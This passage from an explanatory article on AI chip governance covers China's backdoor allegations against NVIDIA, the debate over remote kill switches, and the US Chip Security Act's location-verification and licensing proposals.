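The manufacturer currently controls the signing keys, and most AI chips have an American manufacturer. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers to put tracking features in exported chips.

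NVIDIA denied the allegation. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, unlike optional software under the customer's control.

The warning about hackers is reasonable, since anyone who stole the key to a kill switch could disable many chips. NVIDIA's denial is harder for a foreign government to check because the company's designs are closed. A chip without a kill switch could also receive one later through a signed firmware update, as proposals for offline licensing assume. An operator could refuse the update but would then miss NVIDIA's later security fixes.

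The political objection would remain even if the engineering were flawless. Remote shutdown would give the few countries that make advanced chips power over everyone else's computing. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari also cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules encourage the rival to develop its own technology faster. Chips that another country could disable might have the same effect.

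### The Chip Security Act

The US bill at the centre of this dispute, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips, not training. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

A server in a known place can help locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without relaying the message to something near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

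The bill doesn't require this method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for the auditors. The objection is good, but Commerce could meet it by requiring unannounced audits.

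*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined a draft that doesn't require kill switches and prohibits features that disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones more intrusive measures, including telemetry and slowing chips down, until a feasibility study is done. These limits answer part of China's complaint, though a later Congress could remove them.

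In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

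Foster supports the bill and is describing a private conversation, so the quotation alone proves little. But it matches Ansari's rating of software-based location checks as near-term. The association may be right that nobody has tested them on millions of chips, but "infeasible" looks much harder to defend.

The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for it for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not released the final text.

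Faisal reports that on 30 November NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The software can track processors for US government audits. The new requirement makes NVIDIA's distinction between a built-in control and a voluntary tool less reassuring to foreign customers, although tracking a chip is still very different from being able to stop it.

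To check a rule on training, a verifier needs a list of chips, and the Act would help mainly with that list. A location check might reveal that 10,000 chips had left their approved data centre, but it could not show whether the chips that stayed were training a model or sitting idle. The check would also apply only to exported chips, so it would not affect a developer training in the United States.

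Foster intends to go further by introducing a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. The original plan, as Reuters described it, would have tracked chips and also prevented unlicensed ones from starting up. The new bill would come much closer to the licensing schemes proposed for training, and would give whoever issued the licences the power over foreign data centres that Chinese officials say they fear.
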